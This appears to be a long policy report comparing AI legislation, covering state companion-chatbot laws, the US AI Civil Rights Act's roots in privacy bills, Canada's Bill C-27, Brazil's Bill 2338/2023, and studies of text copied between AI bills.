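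SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, but its general notice requirement may not apply to the most obvious ones because of a condition inherited from consumer protection law. A company must give the notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. That condition makes sense for a sales bot that customers might mistake for a shop assistant. But a company that openly sells an AI girlfriend can argue that no reasonable customer is misled, and so it owes its adult users no notice, however attached they become.

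Consumer protection law also prohibits unfair practices, an idea that fits chatbots better than deception does. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An isolated teenager may be unable to avoid an injury even when he knows all the facts. States have sued chatbot companies over more than hidden bots. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

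### From notices to safety duties

By late October 2026, at least fifteen states had enacted laws specific to chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists sixteen such laws in those states, and further laws in California in September and New York in October bring the total to eighteen. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, used a narrower count in June that gave eleven states, and they expected Hawaii to follow, which it did. Their count omits Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which had enacted chatbot laws in 2025.

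Eichen and Leong found that the laws in their count shared the same basic structure. Much of the copying is now from one chatbot law to another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) identifies SB 243 as the model for definitions based on what a system can do, such as simulate a social relationship. It traces definitions based on how a system behaves to New York's 2025 law. A bill with the second kind of definition might cover a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions and asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

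Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that six of that year's seven key chatbot bills required a notice that the chatbot was not human. The 2026 laws kept the notice and often required chatbots to repeat it. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A fixed reminder avoids the error in SB 243 because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is misled. The teenager with the companion app still learns nothing new from it, although a reminder that also suggests a break might interrupt a long session.

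Disclosure rules contain nothing like the crisis protocols in chatbot laws. All the laws in MultiState's count require operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm to help, such as the 988 crisis line. Georgia and Washington also cover eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people. These duties apply to the conversation itself, so they can help even a user who already knows he is talking to a chatbot. But they depend on the software detecting a crisis, which a user may express indirectly or over many weeks.

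Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum noted that most proposals reacted to distress instead of preventing it, and that none limited session length. California went further in September with Senate Bill 1119, which OpenAI supported. Lecher reports that the law will impose time limits for minors, require safety plans and make operators alert parents if their chatbots detect a threat of self-harm. ABC News adds that developers must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. The audit requirement improves on the self-written assessments in Colorado's 2024 act.

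New York took a different approach in October by banning twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18. A companion chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person or has emotions, flatter the child, or encourage secrecy. The ban would apply even if the child knows the chatbot is software. A tutoring chatbot that praises a good essay might also be flattering a child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

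Unlike most privacy acts, several chatbot laws also let users sue. SB 243 allows an injured person to claim at least $1,000 per violation, and Oregon's law also provides statutory damages. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares the right to sue in Washington's law to the one in the state's My Health My Data Act, a privacy law on health information. Private suits matter more for a harmful conversation than for a missing notice, because the victim or their family can identify the injury and often has the chat record. Proving that the chatbot caused the injury may still be difficult.

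Companies may also challenge these laws in court. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that recurring notices and mandatory reports on what users say could raise free speech objections under the First Amendment.

### Rules for minors and the problem of knowing a user's age

A rule for minors applies only if the company can tell who is a minor. MultiState found that some chatbot laws require operators to check or estimate users' ages, some protect users whom the operator knows or should reasonably believe to be minors, and others apply their restrictions to everyone.

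Children's privacy and design laws had already tried similar solutions, though the chatbot laws resemble them only in structure. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 covers operators of general-audience websites only if they have actual knowledge that they are collecting data from a child under 13. SB 243's extra duties likewise depend on whether the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 requires companies to either estimate the ages of child users or give all users the protections meant for children.

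New York's link to an older law is better documented. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul presented the chatbot law as building on the state's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, which regulates social media feeds. Under the chatbot law, companies must offer several ways to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government ID, and must delete the age data afterwards. The social media act has very similar safeguards. Hochul's statement confirms the policy connection, but not who drafted the age rules or which text they used.

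An actual-knowledge standard works poorly if a company can avoid knowing a user's age by never asking. Companion chatbots add a difficulty that the 1998 act did not have to address. The teenager in the example may never enter his birth date, but he may mention his homework, his maths teacher and his sixteenth birthday in conversation. The company's records then contain his age, although no employee has read it. The company could argue that it didn't "know" his age, but that argument is much harder to make under a standard that also covers what the operator should reasonably believe.

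Checking every user's age closes the gap but requires more personal data, including from adults. New York's deletion rule limits that cost.

Crisis detection creates a sharper conflict with privacy law, which is generally meant to limit how much a company learns about a child. To alert parents under California's new law, an operator must analyse a teenager's most private conversations. At the New York signing, Hochul described a sixteen-year-old who had told a chatbot about his suicidal intentions but never told his parents. An alert might have given them a chance to help. But another teenager might stop confiding in a chatbot that alerts his parents, or might have good reason to fear their reaction.

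## National bills built on privacy bills: the United States, Canada and Brazil

State legislators could copy privacy acts already in force. Congress had no such act, so the main federal civil rights bill on AI derives from a privacy bill that never became law. Canada's government put a new AI act and a new privacy act in a single bill. Brazil's legislators wrote their AI bill after the country's data protection law took effect.

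### From a privacy bill to the AI Civil Rights Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, which U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced as S.5152, would ban developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that discriminate in decisions on matters like jobs, housing and credit. The ban covers unjustified disparate impact. The landlord from the Colorado example would have to show that its tenant-screening score was necessary for a legitimate interest, and would still lose if an alternative could serve that interest with a smaller gap between groups.

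Most of the Senate bill's text comes from the Online Civil Rights Act, the model bill whose exemptions also appear in Virginia's AI bill. Pham and colleagues compared the two federal texts sentence by sentence. They skipped sentences of fewer than ten words and scored each remaining pair by how much text must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. When they plotted the scores with one bill's sentences along each axis, the close matches formed an almost straight line, which means the Senate bill keeps many of the model's sentences and their order. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which co-wrote the study, had endorsed the Senate bill, but both texts are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

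The Senate bill has one large omission, the model bill's title on data security. That title would have limited companies to the personal data they needed, required consent before they trained an algorithm on it, and let people see, correct or delete it. The Senate bill's table of contents also lacks the model's sections on deceiving voters and labelling AI-generated content.

The *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's model bill, has an unusually well-documented origin. According to its published summary, its drafters modified a federal privacy bill, the *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), "to fit the specific contexts of algorithmic systems" and took concepts from several AI proposals, including California's AB 331.

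| Subject | Privacy bill (2022) | Model bill (2023) | S.5152 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination ban applies to | Collecting, processing or transferring personal data | Offering, licensing or using an algorithm | The same acts, plus promoting and selling |
| Who must comply | Covered entities and service providers | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
| Does the ban depend on personal data? | Yes | No | No |
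| Employee data | Outside the definition of protected data | Outside it, in almost the same words | Inside it |
| Who evaluates a risky algorithm before use | The company | An independent auditor | An independent auditor, at least for developers |

The most important change is to the definition of a covered algorithm. The privacy bill covered only algorithms that made or assisted decisions "with respect to covered data", its term for personal data. The model bill changed this phrase to "with respect to a consequential action", so its ban can apply to software that uses no personal data, such as the model of local rents that Colorado's 2026 act probably doesn't cover. The independent auditor also addresses the weakness of self-written assessments.

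Other parts changed less. The privacy bill's civil rights section already had the three exemptions that Virginia's bill shares with the model, which cover self-testing, diversifying an applicant pool and private clubs. Virginia's phrase about redressing "historical discrimination" nearly matches one in the model but none in the privacy bill, so Virginia's text is closer to the model.

The privacy bill also excluded "employee data", including information that an employer collects about a job applicant solely for hiring. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law kept that exclusion even though its model bill covers hiring, pay and dismissal. The copied passage still refers to "a covered entity acting as a prospective employer", but the model bill's list of definitions doesn't include "covered entity", the privacy bill's term for a regulated company.

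The exclusion does less damage here than in Virginia's bill, which left workers out of its definition of "consumer". The model leaves out only their data, and its ban on discrimination doesn't depend on the definition of "personal data", so a rejected applicant could still sue over a biased hiring score. But she probably couldn't use the model's data rights to correct a false entry in her application file, so the model still inherits a limited flaw.

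The HR Policy Association's *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* (2022) notes that the association, which represents large employers' human resources executives, had long advocated exclusions like this one in privacy law, including in this bill. That doesn't prove that the association wrote the clause, but it does mean that a civil rights group copied into its own model a limit that employers had sought. The Senate's drafters removed the exclusion, and S.5152 excludes only de-identified data from its definition of personal data.

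Influence may also have run the other way earlier. In 2019, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the advocacy group Free Press Action released a model privacy bill aimed at preventing discrimination through personal data. The civil rights section of the 2022 privacy bill had the same aim, but that similarity alone doesn't show whether its drafters used the earlier model.

Much less of S.5152 appears to come from the American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 privacy bill. The model bill predates the 2024 bill, so any influence must have come while Senate drafters were adapting the model. S.5152 defines "process" to include "retaining, storing", as do the 2022 bill and the model. The 2024 bill's definition, as quoted by Pham and colleagues, omits both words and adds "modifying". S.5152 and the 2024 bill both begin such definitions with a phrase like "with respect to personal data",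 but federal drafters use "with respect to" so often that this is very weak evidence of influence.

### The circular definitions

Pham and colleagues also mapped the definitions in S.5152 and found that three of them form a loop:

- Personal data is information that someone can reasonably link to a person, but not de-identified data.
- De-identified data is information that nobody can reasonably link to a person or device, if the company also meets certain conditions. One condition is a public commitment to process the information only in de-identified form.
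- To process means to perform an operation on personal data.

Suppose a developer removes the names from old tenant files and keeps the files to improve its score. The files are personal data unless they are de-identified, which depends partly on the developer's promise about how it will process them. But the developer "processes" the files only if they are personal data, so the definitions are circular.

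The developer might use this to argue that nothing it does with de-identified files counts as processing, so it can't break a promise about processing them. A court would be unlikely to accept that, because the promise plainly concerns "the information" in the files. Even if one did, the other conditions would still require the developer to take technical measures against re-identification and promise not to attempt it. If the developer keeps a list that matches each file to a tenant's name, the files aren't de-identified, whatever "process" means.

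Pham and colleagues propose removing the reference to personal data from the definition of "process", so that it covers operations on any data. Wherever the bill is meant to regulate only personal data, the text would read "process personal data". One could then decide what counts as processing, use that to decide whether the files are de-identified, and then decide whether they are personal data. The definition of "transfer" needs the same change, because it also refers to personal data and the company's promise covers transfers too.

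A circular definition is more dangerous when it affects which companies a law covers, as in the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, than when it affects one condition in an exception, as in S.5152. The credit reporting act defines a "consumer report" as a communication by a "consumer reporting agency", and a consumer reporting agency as a business that gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. A data broker can say that it isn't an agency because it sells no consumer reports, and that it sells no consumer reports because it isn't an agency. Data brokers have used the definitions to argue that parts of the act don't apply to them, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has acknowledged the circularity.

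Other loops are harmless. The definitions of "developer" and "deployer" in S.5152 refer to each other, partly to make clear that one company can be both. Each definition also describes what the company does, such as designing an algorithm or using one, so a reader can apply it without first applying the other. A program that maps references finds both kinds of loop, but someone has to read the definitions to tell which ones cause problems.

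The loop around personal data is older than S.5152. The 2022 privacy bill has the same loop, but uses "covered data" instead of "personal data", and the model bill copied it. The loop does not defeat the AI bill's purpose, because the ban on discrimination doesn't depend on whether an algorithm uses personal data. Removing the data security title made the loop matter even less, because that title regulated the collection, processing and transfer of personal data most directly.

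A September 2025 House draft of the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) still contains the loop but corrects a different mistake. The 2024 bill disqualified any auditor with a "contractor relationship" with the company, which could have disqualified every outside auditor a company hired. The 2025 draft makes an exception for the audit contract itself. The model bill had mentioned only an employment relationship, so the Senate's drafters introduced this problem when they rewrote it, though their rewrite also fixed the model's error on employee data.

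### A short life in Congress

S.5152 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Markey introduced it, 24 September 2024, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Markey reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act on 2 December 2025, with a companion bill in the House from Representative Yvette Clarke. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) said the new bill was introduced "in partnership with" the committee, which supports the textual evidence of a continuing link. Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) notes that some in Congress were then pushing for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) shows no Senate action after the referral to committee.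 In July 2026, Markey included biased algorithms in a wider "AI accountability agenda", according to Stan's *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (2026).

The provisions on algorithms got further as part of a privacy bill. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) describes the bill's compromises on whether to override state privacy laws and allow private suits, two disputes that had held up earlier attempts. The full House never voted on the bill, but no version of the AI Civil Rights Act appears to have reached a committee vote.

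The provisions were also easy to trade away because they were part of a larger bill. In June 2024 the same committee's leaders circulated a new version of the American Privacy Rights Act. Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) reported that they had cut its section on AI, algorithms and civil rights, including the impact assessments. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), civil rights groups including the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU asked the committee to restore the provisions or stop the bill.

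Even after the cut, the committee called off its 27 June session on the privacy bill moments before it was due to begin, according to The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to private suits, which the bill still allowed. The leaders had lost civil rights groups' support without winning over enough Republicans. The AI provisions probably didn't sink the bill, since it failed without them.

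### Canada: two acts in one bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. The bill combined three acts, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the existing privacy rules for businesses, a second act would have created a tribunal for privacy cases, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* reports that many people were surprised to find AIDA in a privacy bill, and that the government had held no significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand.

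The AI act was not a copy of the privacy act, though the two overlapped in a few places. For example, the AI act made it an offence to build a system with personal information that someone had obtained unlawfully. The Speaker of the House of Commons considered the acts different enough to order a separate vote on the AI act at second reading, when members approve a bill in principle. The two acts' enforcement provisions were also uneven as introduced.

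| Subject | Consumer Privacy Protection Act | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government | The minister, who could delegate to an official in the minister's own department |
| Who imposes administrative penalties | A tribunal, on the commissioner's recommendation | Left to regulations |
| Highest administrative penalty | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Left to regulations |
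| Highest criminal fine | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | The same |
| Private suits | Yes, after an official finding of a violation | None |
| Assessment | Effects on individuals, before using their data without consent for a "legitimate interest" | Whether a system is "high-impact" and, if so, its risks of harm and bias |

The identical maximum fines suggest that the government designed the two acts together. But the AI act lacked the privacy act's independent regulator, and the minister in charge of it was also responsible for promoting Canadian industry. The privacy act would have been more useful to a rejected tenant because, unlike the AI act, it let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that could significantly affect them.

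The bill's main duties applied only to high-impact systems, and it left the criteria for those systems to later regulations. Parliament therefore could not tell whether it would cover tenant screening or hiring software. One witness told the committee studying the bill, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that "we don't know what those are because the criteria are not there". A privacy act can leave details to regulations more safely, because its trigger, the use of personal information, is in the act itself.

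The same witness wanted both acts to include a process for managing risk, with an impact assessment in the privacy act that would feed into enforcement, and outright bans on some uses in the AI act, with other duties matched to the level of risk. The witness preferred the European approach, in which even developers who have shown that their system is low-risk have some obligations. That would make it harder for a company to escape the law by classifying its own product as harmless, which the Workday clause also allows.

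In late 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used for employment, health care, policing and decisions on services. The amendments answered much of the objection but came more than a year after the government introduced the bill.

Another problem was that the bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, damage to property or economic loss to "an individual". Critics asked Parliament to add harm to groups. A separate definition of biased output included indirect discrimination, so it might have covered the landlord's tenant-screening score. Neither definition would have covered a system that misleads voters across a district, because the damage is to an election more than to any one voter. Privacy law can usually define harm through individuals because each record describes a person, but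 this works less well for AI.

### The end of Bill C-27

The committee was still reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and Parliament's session ended, killing every unfinished bill. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, set AIDA's failure within that political turbulence. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns* said that blaming the resignation was too easy, because all the parties had promised to update privacy law and shared responsibility for the delays in committee.

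Joining the acts probably slowed both. The committee had to hear witnesses on two large subjects, and the AI act came last in the bill, so members would reach it only after settling the privacy provisions. The privacy reform had to wait while members argued over an AI act that the government was rewriting. But Wagner (2025) notes that bills on cyber security and online harms died on the same day, and neither was joined to an AI act. A separate AI bill might well have died too, though a privacy bill on its own would have had a better chance because it would have replaced a law that businesses and regulators already knew.

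The Liberals stayed in power after the April 2025 election, but Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, ruled out reviving AIDA in its old form. He said that June that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and he treated privacy legislation as a separate task.

### Brazil: a data protection law that came first

Brazil already had a privacy law, so it did not have to pass privacy and AI rules together. Its General Data Protection Law, passed in 2018 and in effect since 2020, gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, and Bill 2338/2023 builds on that right. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the bill in May 2023 from a draft by a commission of legal experts. The commission's rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, is a data protection scholar.

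Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets a person ask for a review of a decision that affects her interests and was based solely on automated processing of her personal data. She can also ask for the criteria behind the decision. If the company withholds the criteria as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. In that respect the law went further than many American privacy acts.

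But the review doesn't have to involve a human, so a company can have one automated system check another. The 2018 text required review "by a natural person", but the government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it.

| Subject | Data protection law, Article 20 | AI bill, as the Senate passed it |
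|---|---|---|
| What a person can challenge | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data | Decisions, recommendations and predictions of AI systems that are high-risk or have relevant legal effects |
| Explanation | The criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | The system's decision, recommendation or prediction, also subject to trade secrets |
| Human review | Not required | A right, depending on context, risk and the state of the technology |
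| Who holds the rights | The person whom the data describes | Affected people and groups |

If the applicant whom software ranked 300th out of 500 sought review under Article 20, the employer could argue, as under the GDPR, that the recruiter's involvement meant the decision wasn't solely automated. The AI bill keeps the older law's idea of individual review but removes two of the limits that fit AI worst. It covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so the applicant could challenge the ranking itself. It also mentions groups, which might help when a pattern of discrimination is visible only across many applications.

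Brazil's bill would have the data protection authority coordinate a national system of AI regulation. Existing regulators, such as the central bank, would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the authority would cover areas that have no regulator. The highest fine, 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil up to 50 million reais per violation, is close to the one in the data protection law. The bill cites that law, so its drafters clearly knew it, but the similar fine does not by itself prove that they copied it.

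Using an existing authority avoids the years that a new one would need to hire staff and establish procedures. However, an office that has only worked on personal data would have to judge medical software, credit models and general-purpose AI, some of which cause harm without misusing anyone's data. The sector regulators would partly make up for that inexperience, but only if the authority can settle disputes between them.

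The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, about nineteen months after its introduction. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies took it up in 2025, but the chamber had not voted by the end of that year. The data protection law gave the bill a regulator and a set of rights to start from, which probably helped it through the Senate. However, much of the argument was about matters that the older law doesn't settle, such as whether AI developers should pay for the copyrighted works they train on.

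## What bill databases show about how much is copied

Pham and colleagues checked 1,804 AI bills for wording shared with known model bills, using the same sentence comparison that tied S.5152 to its model. Counting the bills that match can show how common text reuse is, which single cases can't.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

RapidFuzz, the software library that Pham and colleagues used, scores how similar two sentences are. It counts the fewest characters it must delete or insert to turn one sentence into the other, subtracts that number from their combined length, and divides the result by the combined length. RapidFuzz's own example compares "this is a test" with and without an exclamation mark. The two versions total 29 characters and differ by one, so they score 28/29, or 96.6 per cent.

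California's SB 53 and a Massachusetts bill, S.2630, provide a real pair. Each has a sentence ordering an official to revoke a regulation if a federal reporting standard no longer qualifies. The official is "The Office of Emergency Services" in California and "The attorney general" in Massachusetts, and the rest of the sentence is identical. California's version has 146 characters and Massachusetts's has 134, which makes 280. A few letters in the two officials' titles already line up, so the change takes 21 deletions and 9 insertions:

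score = 1 − 30/280 = 89 per cent

Pham and colleagues treat two sentences as similar if they score 80 per cent. They used a "partial" version of the score, which compares the shorter sentence with the best-matching part of the longer one, so this pair would score slightly higher. A sentence copied whole into a longer one scores 100 per cent.

Two sentences can have a high similarity score but different legal effects. If Massachusetts legislators added "not" after "shall", they would reverse the rule, but the old and new versions would still score more than 98 per cent.

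### Twenty-five matches in 1,804 bills

The sample contains 1,564 state bills and 240 federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Pham and colleagues compared them with one model bill each from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative legislators and businesses that writes model bills on many subjects. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 per cent or more for similarity to the bill's text.

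| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matches were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

That makes 25 matches, or about 1.4 per cent of the sample. The share is low partly because most of the bills dealt with subjects these models don't cover. More than 500 were about task forces, and another 500 or so were about deepfakes and other generated content. Only 319 were in the group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, where the three models mostly belong. If all 25 matches came from that group, they would make up nearly 8 per cent of it.

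Pham and colleagues searched the database for three models rather than comparing every bill with every other, so neither figure is a general rate of copying. Colorado's borrowing from Connecticut, for instance, would not show up in these counts.

The dates also make it hard to tell which bill copied which. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, but four of the matching bills date from that year. Some may have gained the matching text later, since the study used each bill's latest version. Others may share older sources with the model bill, whose drafters worked from the 2022 federal privacy bill and California's AB 331. Text that matches the model bill could therefore have come from a privacy bill.

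Pham and colleagues raise the same problem with the three 2023 bills that match Workday's draft, since those bills may have influenced the draft instead of copying it. ALEC finished its model in August 2024, after most state legislatures had ended their sessions, so the two 2024 bills that match the model may also be older than it.

Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organised opposition may have contributed. With numbers this small, a few sponsors changing their minds would produce the same drop.

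The database results largely agree with The Record's investigation of Workday, but they add an Oklahoma bill and leave out Connecticut's Senate Bill 2. Both can be right, because The Record looked for important passages, while the ten-sentence rule measures how much text two bills share. James Maroney also rewrote the Connecticut bill during 2024, and the database contains only the latest version.

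The Connecticut case shows that the ten-sentence rule can miss short but important copying. A bill that took only the "controlling factor" clause from Workday would copy far fewer than ten sentences, although that clause can decide which software the law covers. Virginia's definition of "consumer" raises the same problem, because it is at most a few sentences long.

### Copying within states and between them

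Kim's (2025) dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim found that legislators within a state reintroduce bills from earlier sessions and file near-duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states often use similar rhetoric, but few reuse text from another state's earlier bills. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects legislative routine or a wish to signal concern rather than the direct spread of a policy.

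*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper probably from the same research, describes copying between states as rare and mostly limited to definitions. Only a short summary appears to be public, and it includes no counts and no threshold for how similar two texts had to be.

Virginia's bills fit this description. In 2025, legislators filed a version of the same public-sector bill in each chamber. Michelle Maldonado's 2024 bill acquired the privacy act's definition of "consumer" in committee, and her 2025 bill used it again. Repetition within a state can therefore carry an inherited error from one year's bill to the next. If legislators mostly copy definitions, the copied text may be short but still determine whom a law protects.

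*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019) covers far more bills. USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills with known model legislation and found at least 10,000, introduced over eight years, that legislators had copied almost entirely from models. More than 2,100 of those became law. The copied bills made up roughly 1 per cent of the total, close to the figure for AI, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the journalists counted only near-complete copies and checked against many more models.

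Shared wording is still a reasonable sign of shared policy. Among about 500,000 state bills on all subjects, bills on the same policy tend to share more text, and so do bills whose sponsors have similar politics.

### How SB 53 spread

Pham and colleagues' sample ends before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Kim's dissertation also predates the act, so neither covers the clearest example of one AI law copying another. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

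The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), the bill with the 89 per cent sentence, was filed nine days after Newsom signed the California act. It has the same short title, nearly all the same definitions and the same maximum penalty of $1 million. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe it as reproducing California's text.

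The drafters mostly replaced names. California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, became MassCompute. The drafters kept California's word "subdivision", although the bill's opening section, on a state fund for AI companies, uses "subsection".

Some of the replacements introduced errors. The drafters merged two California sections into one without relettering the paragraphs, so the new section has two paragraphs marked (c), one on transparency reports and one on incident reports. A cross-reference to "subdivision (c)" could mean either. Another provision lets employees use "the hotline described in this section", but the section describes no hotline. The California original probably referred to a hotline in a different statute.

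A court could probably work out what these provisions mean. A more serious problem is that the bill also copies SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

Legislators later tried to attach the same text to larger bills. In the House, they offered it as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. By July 2026 the Senate's economic development bill contained a version, and an amendment (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would add a duty to publish risk reports. A database that records bills but not their amendments can miss this kind of copying.

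The history of New York's RAISE Act is better evidence of copying than wording alone. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the act with a proposal that City & State (2025) called "nearly verbatim" to SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

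Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York used to define a large developer by computing power and now uses California's revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

Other states added to the text or changed it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list frontier model bills from early 2026 in Illinois, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as well as Massachusetts. Illinois Senate Bill 3261 repeats some of SB 53's legislative findings almost word for word, with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature". It also requires an outside auditor and a plan to protect children. The Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills include child protection duties too, while Michigan's is closer to the original RAISE Act.

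Illinois eventually enacted a different bill, Senate Bill 315. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the Illinois law shares its scope, definitions and core duties with the California and New York laws, and infers that the three are "an intentionally coordinated set". The paper also describes a June 2026 draft by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would turn the three states' approach into federal law and override other state laws. Copying between states is common in this small group, though it may be rare across AI bills as a whole.

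### What the comparisons miss

An edit-based score can't detect a good paraphrase. For example, the revocation sentence could be reworded as "If a federal standard stops qualifying, the attorney general must withdraw the rule that approved it." The duty would be much the same, but the score would fall well below 80 per cent.

Other methods compare meaning. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of state advice to schools, counts exact matches of five, eight and ten words. It also counts sentences with nearly the same meaning, using Sentence-BERT, a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, recommend the same general technique for searching legislative summaries because it finds related passages even when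 no words match exactly. But it can also flag text that wasn't copied, since two legislators who want the same rule may write sentences with the same meaning without either having seen the other's bill.

Scores that compare laws sentence by sentence don't capture shared structure, such as the similar roles in Colorado's 2024 AI act and privacy law, so a person has to read both laws to see it.

No published study appears to have compared AI bills in bulk with older privacy acts or breach notification laws, so Pham and colleagues' figures can't show how often legislators copied a cure period or a ban on private suits from a privacy act.

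Such a search would be harder because they shortened the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the text around keywords such as "artificial intelligence". On average, 23 per cent of each bill remained. An enforcement section copied from a privacy act may never mention AI, so the cut could remove it.

Researchers could run the same comparison on full texts, using the state privacy and breach laws in place of the three models. They could also look for single matching sentences as well as groups of ten. That would find Virginia's definition of "consumer", but it would also produce many false leads. For example, SB 53 and the Massachusetts bill both define an "affiliate" as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, but federal securities rules have used nearly the same words for decades. Researchers would still have to check each match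 for evidence of where the wording came from.

### Why the trackers' totals differ

The share of bills that copy also depends on how many bills are counted as AI bills, and the main trackers' counts differ widely. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, has one of the broadest lists, and IAPP has one of the narrowest. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, searched about 1.45 million state bills by keyword and checked their results against NCSL's list.

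| Tracker or study | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| NCSL | 1,033 bills in 2025 | State bills on AI in almost any setting, including government use, crime and elections |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 bills in 2025 | State bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI |
| IAPP | A selective list | Bills on AI governance that apply to private companies across sectors |
| AGORA | An archive, not a yearly count | Laws, bills and other documents, each with its text, a summary and subject tags |
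| Pham and colleagues | 1,804 bills, 2023 to April 2025 | State and federal bills that pass a keyword test, without budget bills |
| Langehennig and Roney | 3,124 bills | State bills that pass a stricter keyword test |

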